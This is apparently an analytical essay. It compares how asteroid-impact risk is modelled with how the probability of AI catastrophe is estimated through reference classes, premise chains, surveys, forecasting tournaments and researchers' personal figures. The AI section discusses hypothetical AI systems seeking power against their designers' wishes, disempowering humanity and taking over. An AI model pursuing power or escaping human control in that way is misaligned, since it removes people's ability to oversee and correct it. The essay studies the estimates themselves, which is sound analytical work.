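| Impact energy (Mt) | Minimum share affected | Nominal share affected | Maximum share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 200,000 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 600,000 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 million | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 million | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 80 million | 70% | 90% | 100% |

For each simulated impact, PAIR takes the energy and draws a random severity factor, which determines where the result falls between the minimum and the maximum. An impact of 600,000 Mt can therefore affect anywhere from nobody to 40% of humanity, or more than three billion people. The random factor has to account for everything else that affects the result, including the amount of soot, the season and the size of the world's food stocks. Once the curve starts to rise, each doubling of the energy adds ten percentage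 points. A calculation based on climate and crop models would probably not produce such round numbers.

The curve can account for most of the result even when global effects are unlikely. NASA's exercise for the 2023 Planetary Defense Conference featured an invented asteroid between 150 meters and 2 kilometers wide. Only 6% of the simulated impacts had global effects, but these affected 370 million people on average. They therefore contributed about 22 million to the overall average of 24 million people affected per impact. Even at the exercise's highest energy, 160,000 Mt, the minimum and nominal shares are zero, so everyone counted under global effects came from the pessimistic side of the curve. If PAIR had used only the nominal values, the overall average would have been a small fraction of 24 million.

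The curve matters most for long-term risk, the average harm expected from all asteroids together. It played no part in the 2025 and 2027 exercises, because the asteroids in them were too small to have global effects. In *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)* (2019), Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues tested how much long-term risk depends on the curve's shape. They describe global effects as the largest hazard in such assessments, and the curve as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". Modelling local damage is a smaller problem, because uncertainty about the asteroids themselves outweighs any error in the blast models.

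The researchers first shifted the curve's onset, the energy at which harm begins. They then changed the curve's slope while holding its middle, lower end or upper end in place. For each version, they recalculated the yearly probability of an impact that affects at least a given number of people. The onset affected the results more than any other feature of the curve.

The reason is that smaller impacts are much more frequent. By the Palermo scale's formula for background risk, two-thirds of the impacts above any given energy have less than four times that energy. Most impacts with global effects would therefore be fairly close to the onset, and moving the onset adds or removes many of them. In PAIR's table, the maximum share starts to rise at 40,000 Mt and the minimum share only at about 600,000 Mt. Impacts above 40,000 Mt are roughly nine times as frequent as impacts above 600,000 Mt.

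Mathias and colleagues next planned to link the onset of global effects to the physics of impacts. They expected this could change both long-term risk estimates and plans for preventing or preparing for an impact. NASA's public description of the model shows no sign of such a link so far. In August 2026, Wheeler and colleagues still described global effects as depending on impact energy and "a randomly sampled severity factor", the same wording as in 2023.

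Dai and Timmermann's results suggest that the energy at which PAIR starts counting global effects may be too high. The largest asteroid they simulated, 739 meters wide, would have an energy of about 25,000 Mt if it had a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimeter and a speed of 20 kilometers per second. PAIR counts no global effects at that energy, even under its most pessimistic assumptions, yet plant growth on land fell by more than a third in the simulation.

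Earlier estimates of the dust's effect were also lower. Optical depth measures how opaque a dust layer is. At an optical depth of 1, 37% of direct sunlight passes through without hitting a particle, and at 2 only 14% does. Morrison and colleagues relied on a calculation by Toon and others in which an impact on land had to reach 100,000 Mt to produce an optical depth of about 1. The dust that Dai and Timmermann modeled reached an optical depth of about 2 at roughly a quarter of that energy. Part of the difference may arise because they modeled extremely fine particles, which earlier researchers had not explored in much detail. They also started from an upper limit for the amount of dust. The comparison is therefore not enough to set a new onset, but it suggests that PAIR's maximum share is not a true worst case.

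### How the threshold got its value

The curve replaced a simpler idea, a single threshold for global catastrophe. *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (Boslough, 2019) describes how Chapman and Morrison used such a threshold in 1994, in the first comprehensive risk assessment for asteroids and comets. For smaller impacts, they estimated deaths from the known effects of nuclear weapons. Above a diameter of about 1.5 kilometers, they assumed that at least a quarter of humanity would die, rising to everyone for the largest impacts. They joined these estimates into one "kill curve" that gave the number of deaths for an asteroid of any size. The long-run average came to about 3,000 deaths a year.

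Morrison and colleagues based their threshold on food supply. They reasoned that a temperature drop of a few degrees lasting many months would cut harvests enough to cause mass starvation. Toon and others calculated that an impact of 100,000 megatons (Mt) would affect the climate about as much as the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused crop failures in several regions. At 1 million Mt, less than 1% of sunlight would get through the dust. Toon and others called the energies in between a "grey area". Morrison and colleagues chose 500,000 Mt, near its upper end, and gave a range of 50,000 to 5 million Mt. Stony asteroids with those energies would be just under 1 to just under 4 kilometers in diameter.

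A person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact was 1 in 5,000 if the threshold was at the bottom of that range and 1 in 100,000 if it was at the top. In PAIR's current nominal curve, the share of humanity affected reaches a quarter at about 900,000 Mt, which is within the same threshold range, although the earlier definition counted deaths rather than people affected.

The threshold was uncertain, but it helped NASA decide what to look for first. The largest asteroids accounted for most of the risk and were the easiest to find, because they are bright and number only about a thousand. NASA received a directive in 1998 to find 90% of near-Earth objects more than 1 kilometer wide, and the surveys have since passed that goal.

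These discoveries are the main reason the estimate fell to the 91 deaths a year in the National Academies' 2010 report. That figure came from the astronomer Alan Harris, who explained it in round numbers in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. An impact that kills a billion people once in a million years causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. By then, surveys had found asteroids that accounted for about 90% of the risk, and none of them was going to hit Earth in the next century or so, which left about 100 deaths a year. The assumption that a large impact would kill about a billion people did not change.

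Mark Boslough, a physicist on one of the study's panels, wrote a dissent, *Minority Opinion* (Boslough, 2010), mainly because the steering committee had removed a comparison with deaths from climate change. The dissent also shows how much the figure of 91 depends on the size at which an asteroid is assumed to cause a global catastrophe. Harris had assumed 1.5 kilometers, but the best estimate at the time was 3 kilometers, which means eight times the energy. Astronomers had already found all the near-Earth asteroids wider than 3 kilometers, so with the higher threshold, the best estimate of the chance of an asteroid catastrophe this century was zero, excluding comets from the outer solar system.

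With the lower threshold, about 30 asteroids were still undiscovered, and the chance that one of them would hit Earth before 2100 was 0.0005%, or about 1 in 18 million per year over 90 years. If such an impact killed a billion people, that would average 56 deaths a year, which is close to the half of Harris's figure that comes from impacts above the threshold. That half would fall almost to zero if the threshold were 3 kilometers.

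Boslough concluded that the 2010 figure of 91 was an upper bound because it assumed a threshold as low as 1.5 kilometers. But that holds only if the true threshold is no lower. PAIR's global effects begin at about 1 kilometer, and Dai and Timmermann found serious crop losses from even smaller asteroids. If those losses led to mass starvation, the 2010 figure would be too low.

The members of the study also disagreed about what kind of number this was. Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the steering committee, told Scientific American that some entries in its table of yearly deaths came from statistics and others from assumptions, some shakier than others. Boslough pointed out that most victims of a very large impact would die of starvation, exposure or violence as farming and civilization collapsed. Any estimate of these deaths depends on how people would behave in such a collapse, which astronomical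 surveys cannot measure.

### Whether a threshold exists

Baum surveyed the literature on asteroid risk and found that researchers recognize the human consequences as a major uncertainty but mostly study the physical and environmental effects. They understand direct injuries relatively well. For the human effects of a worldwide change in climate, they rely mainly on the threshold for global catastrophe, which Baum calls "deeply uncertain" and thinks "may not even exist".

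If there is no threshold, the harm might simply grow with the size of the impact. Morrison and colleagues accepted that the change from local to global damage could be gradual. Size might also be only one of several factors that matter. Boslough (2019) sees no reason to expect the threshold to correspond to a definite size. An asteroid that sets off firestorms could cause an impact winter, while one just as large might have little global effect if it fell into a deep ocean. The time of year also mattered in Dai and Timmermann's simulations, where an impact in January had stronger effects overall than one in June because more of the dust stayed over the northern continents at first.

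PAIR's curve avoids part of this criticism because it rises gradually and allows a wide range of outcomes at each energy. But it still assumes that an impact below 40,000 Mt harms nobody beyond the reach of its blast, heat and tsunami. Mathias and colleagues found that the risk was more sensitive to this onset than to any other feature of the curve. Baum proposes a much lower policy boundary for global environmental effects, an asteroid diameter of 100 meters.

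The uncertainty is smaller for the largest asteroids. Boslough considers it certain that a 5-kilometer asteroid, with about 10 million Mt of energy, would cause a global catastrophe and kill billions of people. Impacts of that size happen about once in 30 million years. Mass extinctions are rarer, so such impacts evidently do not always cause one. The geological record therefore provides some evidence about the threshold for extinction, but none about the collapse of civilization, because no impact on that scale has happened since civilization began.

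Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that the threshold can be calculated. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that data from nuclear weapons tests and "a few physics-informed assumptions" are enough to work out what it would take to raise so much dust that the skies stay dark for a long time and global agriculture collapses.

Scientists can calculate much of this from physics. An asteroid's mass and speed determine its energy, and weapons data show how far a blast of a given energy does damage. Given the amount of dust and its particle size, a climate model can calculate how much sunlight the dust blocks and, less precisely, how much temperatures and rainfall change. Crop models can then estimate the effect on plants.

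But weapons tests are of limited use for finding the threshold. The most powerful one, a Soviet test in 1961, released about 50 Mt, and global effects in PAIR begin at 800 times that energy. According to Boslough, scaling from weapons data works well only for impacts too small to have global environmental effects. To estimate the amount of fine dust and soot, researchers therefore rely mainly on the debris of one much larger impact 66 million years ago. Even with weapons data and a physical model of the dust, Morrison and colleagues thought their energy threshold could be wrong by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

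In Dai and Timmermann's simulation, yields fell by half in one season and rose above normal in another. Whether that amounts to an agricultural collapse also depends on how much food is in storage, what farmers plant next and whether countries keep exporting. These factors affect the number of deaths, and even a perfect climate model would not predict them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about existential risk, and their argument is much stronger for an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. An impact of that size would probably devastate agriculture under any reasonable assumptions about dust and soot. Far smaller and more frequent impacts dominate estimates of long-term risk, and for those the result depends heavily on where researchers assume the harm begins.

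## What asteroid models leave out about how societies respond

People's decisions help determine the outcome of a catastrophe, which makes the outcome harder to estimate. This difficulty affects asteroid estimates once they go beyond the physical damage, but it affects estimates of AI catastrophe from the start.

The research Baum surveyed in 2018 covers direct injuries best and omits some possibilities entirely, including a nuclear war started by someone mistaking an asteroid for a weapon. Later studies describe some of what was missing but give few numbers.

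### An airburst mistaken for an attack

On July 25, 2018, a small asteroid exploded 43 kilometers above Thule Air Base in Greenland, where the United States operates a missile-warning radar. The explosion released 2.1 kilotons of energy and did no damage. Bryner (2018) writes in *This Meteor 'Exploded' Over Greenland, But Nobody Saw It* that there were no eyewitness reports and that objects this small are impossible to detect before they arrive. US government sensors recorded the event, and the first public report came six days later, when a NASA scientist posted about it online.

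*Threats from space* (2014) cites a survey that found dozens of asteroid explosions of at least one kiloton since 2000. Their danger depends on where and when they happen. On June 6, 2002, during a military standoff between India and Pakistan, an asteroid exploded over the Mediterranean with about the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. General Simon Worden of US Strategic Command told Congress that October that it could have exploded over India or Pakistan had it arrived a few hours earlier, according to remarks reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Warning over Confusion Between Asteroid, Nuclear Explosions* (2002). As far as Worden knew, neither country had sensors that could distinguish an asteroid explosion from a nuclear one. A model of physical damage would give a toll of about zero whether the asteroid exploded there or over the Mediterranean.

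The United States is less likely to make this mistake. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003), a report for the OECD, explains that American satellites regularly observe such explosions and that analysts can distinguish them from weapons. Chapman did not know whether other nuclear powers had adequate procedures. The US usually published its data days or weeks after an explosion, which would be too late to calm another country's commanders.

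*Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary of work by its director, Baum, counts seven asteroid explosions between 1990 and 2018 that could have started a conflict in this way. The US military assessed at least two of them as possible nuclear events, including a 173-kiloton explosion over the Bering Sea in 2018.

Seven incidents in 28 years is one every four years. Estimating the risk of war also requires the probability that an incident leads to a nuclear attack, which nobody knows. But even a tiny probability would matter. By Chapman's figures, an asteroid more than 2 kilometers wide hits Earth about once in two million years. Airbursts mistaken for attacks would cause nuclear wars equally often if one incident in 500,000 led to war. Such a war might involve only a few weapons, so the two events are not equally severe.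 Still, the comparison helps explain why Baum proposes a policy boundary of 1 meter in diameter for inadvertent nuclear war, a hundredth of the boundary for global environmental effects.

Past false alarms may be a poor guide to the missing number. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that may have threatened to become a nuclear war. In 15 of them, people suspected a nuclear attack when something else had happened, such as an equipment fault. None of the 15 involved an explosion, so an airburst might be harder to dismiss.

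Baum and colleagues nevertheless declined to calculate a probability from these incidents. Estimating the probability of war requires knowing both how often near-misses occur and how likely they are to escalate. During the Cuban missile crisis, by some accounts, a Soviet submarine commander ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and another officer refused, though other accounts hold that the submarine never came close to firing. Chatham House, a British policy institute, concludes that individuals have several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. Another scholar whom Baum and colleagues cite argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. The chance of war also changes with leaders, alert levels and political tensions, so even if scholars agreed on how close past incidents came to war, their conclusion might not apply to the next one.

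An estimate by Martin Hellman shows how much depends on the missing steps. Hellman calculated the yearly rate of full-scale nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban one as

λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

λ is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, and P₁ is the chance that one does. Hellman took both from history, as 0.06 and 0.33. P₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this escalates to full-scale war. No historical record exists for either, so Hellman assumed a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and the whole 25-fold range comes from the two assumed numbers. Even the value of λ is based on only three events. Other assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war run from zero to certainty and are largely intuitive, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*.

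CRASSH's *Less Hollywood more car crash* observes that people have tended to respond calmly to both false alarms and deliberate provocations. A model in which every airburst mistaken for an attack starts a war would therefore badly overestimate the risk of war.

### Failures of trade and infrastructure

In a cascading disaster, one failure causes another, often in a different place or a different part of the economy. Titus, Robertson and colleagues studied ordinary disasters for evidence because modern civilization has "no collective experience" of the wide-ranging effects of a medium-sized impact (*A review of common natural disasters as analogs for asteroid impact effects*, 2023). Scientists have models for many of the separate hazards, but Titus and colleagues think emergency managers would benefit from a framework that links them, so that one model's forecast feeds into the next.

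*Exploring the Space of Possibilities in Cascading Disasters with Catastrophe Dynamics* traces several real disasters whose effects reached far beyond the initial damage. The 2011 earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami, which led to a nuclear accident and blackouts, and car production fell around the world. After the 1923 earthquake near Tokyo, the water network failed and fires spread. False rumors then led to attacks on Koreans, while poor sanitation brought typhoid and dysentery. An engineer with good data might have predicted the broken water pipes but could hardly have predicted the rumors.

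The size of the first event is often a poor guide to the harm that follows. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) describes points where several weaknesses overlap and the secondary effects can exceed those of the original event. A volcanic eruption in Iceland in 2010 closed airspace across northern Europe. It ejected about 500 million tons of material, a two-thousandth of the amount that defines a super-eruption, according to figures in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022). The eruption did so much damage because of where the ash went and how much Europe relied on aviation. PAIR's curve for global effects has no input for either factor.

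Baum also cites research on seven locations where a moderate eruption could disrupt the world economy, including Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors. A small asteroid could do similar damage if it hit Taiwan, but the island covers less than a hundredth of a percent of Earth's surface. The argument is therefore weaker for asteroids than for volcanoes, whose locations are fixed.

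Food trade matters more after a large impact because every country would feel the effects at once. About two-thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. Suppose a country imports half its food and world harvests fall by 10%. If exporters share the shortage evenly, the country loses about a tenth of its supply. If they ban exports to protect their own people, it loses half, or more if its own harvest is also poor. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on regional resilience, warns that such bans can spread from one trading partner to another.

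Farms also need fuel and fertilizer, so a breakdown in trade could cut harvests even where the weather stayed mild. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed. To estimate the deaths, an analyst would have to predict the trade policy of dozens of governments under extreme pressure.

### Evacuation and displacement

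People can sometimes know about an asteroid impact decades ahead, which they never can with an earthquake. In NASA's exercise for the 2025 conference, the impact became certain 13 years in advance. PAIR's estimate of the average number of people affected was 490,000, based on the population of the damaged area. Governments could move nearly everyone out in that time, so an impact that looks deadly in the model might kill very few people. The evacuees would still need homes, work and perhaps a new country.

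People who fled across a border to escape an asteroid impact could not count on legal protection. Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio (2021) point out in *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* that the 1951 Refugee Convention has a closed list of grounds for refugee status, which is partly why the UN refugee agency rejects the term "climate refugee". An approaching asteroid is not on the list either, so they propose a new status, the "impact refugee". They also consider states that lose all their habitable territory, a prospect that low-lying island countries such as Tuvalu already face because of rising seas. If an attempt to deflect the asteroid failed, no current law would oblige other states to help the country it hit.

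Between 2008 and 2018, ordinary disasters forced more than three times as many people to move within their own countries as conflict and violence did. Governments therefore have plenty of experience with evacuations, but mostly within a single country and in response to a familiar kind of event. An asteroid's possible impact points can stretch across continents until late observations narrow them down. Some people might leave long before anyone knew where the asteroid would hit, and others might refuse to go.

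The same tsunami could kill very different numbers of people, depending on how the warning system works. Chapman considered a 200-meter asteroid that falls into the ocean unseen and causes a tsunami. People on distant coasts might have hours to reach higher ground, enough time for a warning to save many of them. But the Pacific warning center relied on earthquake sensors, which Chapman thought might not identify an asteroid impact.

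### Hunger, conflict and cooperation

Chapman wrote that the impact winter after a 2- to 3-kilometer asteroid struck might starve a quarter of humanity "without advance preparation". Estimates that repeat the figure often drop this condition. He thought one could "only speculate" about disease, economic breakdown and changes in the military balance.

The evidence on scarcity and war is mixed. *Climate Endgame*, which examines worst-case climate change, calls the relationship between climate and conflict complicated. A changing climate may make conflict more likely, especially where ethnic conflict already exists. But that evidence comes from slower changes that vary by region, whereas an impact winter would reach every country within months. Governments might fight over grain, or they might be too busy feeding their own people to fight. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff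 Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* treats asteroid risk as comparatively well quantified but finds violent conflict harder to quantify, because it depends on complex social and political consequences.

*Climate Endgame* recommends that risk assessments include people's responses as well as hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Responses can make a disaster worse, as export bans do, but they can also prevent much of the harm. A model that leaves them out can therefore either overstate or understate the death toll.

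Food storage is the simplest example. If a country's food supply fell by half for a year, a six-month reserve would cover the gap, as long as the government could distribute it. With years of warning, countries could build these reserves before the impact. *No Place to Hide?* suggests rationing, managing stocks carefully and making agreements to keep trade open. The study of trade disruption mentioned above examines how a medium-sized city could grow food in and around its urban area, which would reduce the fuel needed for farming and transport.

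Societies have also withstood some severe shocks. By one estimate that Baum cites, COVID-19 had killed about 12.7 million people by January 2022, more than 0.1% of the world's population, yet it did not threaten to collapse civilization. That is evidence of resilience, but the pandemic did not darken the sky or destroy a growing season, and it gives little indication of how much larger a shock the same institutions could survive.

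### Recovery or lasting collapse

Very few asteroids could kill everyone directly. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that even a 10-kilometer asteroid, about as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, would leave some places where people could survive, and considers extinction highly probable only for an object about 100 kilometers wide. The chance that a comet of that size hits within the next century is about two in a trillion. So for nearly every impact worth planning for, the long-term outcome depends on how the survivors respond.

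Researchers disagree about whether survivors of a collapse would recover. Bostrom and Ord, two philosophers who study existential risk, argue briefly that survivors very probably would in most cases. Baum and others, in a more detailed analysis, are less optimistic. One reason for doubt is that other hazards would continue while people rebuild. A civilization recovering from an impact might have to deal with a severe solar storm every few centuries. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise warns that a society still recovering from one catastrophe may be less able to withstand the next.

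To compare collapse with extinction, Baum defines the moral weight of a catastrophe c as

w(c) = expected value lost through c ÷ expected value lost through extinction

Here "value" means the well-being of everyone who would ever live. Extinction has a weight of 1. If survivors of a collapse either recover fully or never recover, the weight of a collapse is roughly the chance that they never recover. Suppose collapse is 50 times as likely as extinction. Collapse would then account for five times as much expected loss as extinction if that chance is 10%, but only a twentieth as much if it is 0.1%.

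Nobody has a sound way to choose between 10% and 0.1%. One group of researchers asked people at a conference presentation for similar numbers, but Baum advises skepticism about the answers. The choice matters less to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because they would give a catastrophe that kills half of humanity a weight of about 0.5 whatever happens afterward.

### The argument from humanity's survival

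Some researchers try to avoid these problems by looking at the past. Humans have survived about 200,000 years of asteroid impacts, ice ages and huge volcanic eruptions. If natural hazards were very likely to cause extinction, humanity would probably not have lasted this long.

Baum illustrates the argument with a formula that risk analysts use for failures that have never happened:

P = 1 / (3n)

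P is the chance of failure per period, and n is the number of periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, P is about 2 in a million per year, or 0.2% per thousand years. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 70% chance of surviving until now, so its survival would not be surprising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated an upper bound of about 7 in 100,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million.

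This reasoning has a weakness called the observation selection effect. People can study their past only if their species survived it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 90% chance of losing its intelligent species over the same period. About 100 species would survive, and all of them would find a past without extinction despite the extreme danger. Such a past may therefore make the risk look lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several corrections for this effect and found that the corrections made little difference. Baum does not assess this finding.

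The effect matters less for estimating the rate of impacts. Astronomers can count asteroids in orbit and craters on the Moon, and this evidence would look much the same whether or not an impact had ended an earlier civilization on Earth. There is no such independent record of how well human societies withstand catastrophes. As Baum notes, modern global civilization has never been destroyed, so analysts have no past cases to count.

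Baum objects to the survival argument mainly because it assumes a constant risk. The rate of impacts has probably changed little in 200,000 years, but human society has changed enormously. For most of history, for example, a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have harmed almost nobody. Today the same storm could damage the power networks and satellites that people depend on, and some studies put the cost in the trillions of dollars.

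A similar change may have made smaller asteroids more dangerous. The lowest energy at which global effects begin in PAIR is 40,000 Mt, and the Palermo scale's formula implies that an impact at least that large happens about once in 160,000 years. Our species would therefore have lived through roughly one, most likely as hunter-gatherers with no ports, fertilizer or power grids to lose. The chance of such an impact in the 10,000 years of civilization was only about 6%. Humanity could therefore have survived this long even if an impact of this size would be likely to bring down a modern society.

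The change could also have made people safer. There are now far more people, living in more places, and they have medicine, science and the means to find asteroids in advance. Baum accepts that some risks may have fallen for these reasons. Baum also agrees that humanity's long survival makes it unlikely that there is a frequent natural hazard that nobody could survive.

The relevant record for the collapse of civilization is much shorter. If modern industrial society is about 200 years old, the formula gives a 1-in-600 chance of collapse per year. That figure is high only because the record is short, and it would be the same for a robust society as for a fragile one.

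## How the probability of AI catastrophe is estimated

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they look for comparable events, split the danger into steps and multiply the probabilities, or ask people for their judgment. People informally call the result p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how this niche topic reached lawmakers and investors in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post about the risks drew more than 110 million views.

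Most of these estimates cover more than the chance that something goes wrong. A probability of extinction from AI also includes the chance that nobody stops it and nobody survives, whereas astronomers calculate the chance of an impact separately from the harm it would do.

### Comparable past events

A reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst uses to estimate how often a new kind of event will happen. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. These are some of the estimates for a 50-year period:

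| Reference class | Quantity | Weighted average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |

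Freitas-Groff's overall range for the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on whether the analyst thinks AI is more like an asteroid or the first humans to reach a continent full of large animals.

The estimate for inventions has the same weakness as the formula Baum used for failures that have never happened. No invention has caused human extinction, so the answer depends on the length of the list. With Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, the chance after n harmless inventions is

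P = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives a risk of about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%. An analyst who counts all explosives as one invention will therefore get a higher risk than one who counts dynamite and TNT separately, even though both use the same history.

Freitas-Groff accepts that people on each side can pick the reference class that suits them, but thinks the exercise still shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. For example, people who give more weight to what humans did to other species should worry more about AI.

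### Multiplying the steps

The best-known model of this kind is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans and outperform humans at important tasks, at a feasible cost | 65% |
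| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

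The product is 5.1%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the premises' probabilities can greatly change their product. Raising every probability by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, would make the product 13%, and lowering every one by ten points would make it 1.6%. This eightfold range matters because few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%.

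A reader of AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by Narayanan and Kapoor, used a similar chain to reach a much lower estimate. The reader gave a 95% chance that AGI will arrive, 65% that powerful AI agents will be built before they become easy to make safe, 20% that people will fail to make them safe, 50% that the agents will be able to take over, and 15% that there will be no well-behaved AI able to stop them. The product is about 1%. Much of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from the reader's optimism about making AI safe.

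Another reader objected that a chain describes only one route to disaster, while many companies are building many systems. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 10%. But developers use similar training methods and face similar pressures, so their risks are not independent, and the total could be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

Splitting the probability of AI catastrophe into components at least makes it possible to ask specialists about each one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four components and tries illustrative values for each. According to the paper, there were no known expert estimates for any of the four.

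### Asking researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, in the largest published survey of the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They worded the question about extinction differently for separate groups. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

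Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. The groups' opinions were closer than these medians suggest, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave at least a 10% chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to double the median.

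Wording mattered even more for the timing of AI progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to two such similar questions were about 70 years apart.

In another question, researchers estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The median estimate was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI improved greatly over those years, but faster progress need not change the estimate, because researchers were already assuming that such machines would arrive.

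Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event. AI researchers had given a median of 5% (and a mean of 16.2%) on nearly the same question. People who attend such an event are probably worried already, and the organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

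*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers are poor independent evidence because such models learn from text that includes the human debate about p(doom).

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its AI Impacts' *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

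### Forecasting tournaments

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 took months, whereas a survey takes a few minutes of a researcher's time. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

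Three years later, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

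On the tournament questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. These results do not support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that anyone who gives any weight to the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters tend to outperform specialists. The experts' better record on AI progress does not make their extinction estimate more credible either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

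The institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and asked how likely AI was to cause one. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers:

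| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that, in the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.1%. The new panel's 10% is slightly lower than the earlier experts' 12%, even though it assumes very fast progress. The two groups are different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

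The threshold makes a far larger difference. The same panel considered a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%.

### Personal judgments from inside the field

Some of the most widely quoted numbers come from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have offered estimates as personal judgments, without a published model behind them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's beside two others:

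| Person | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | About 10% |
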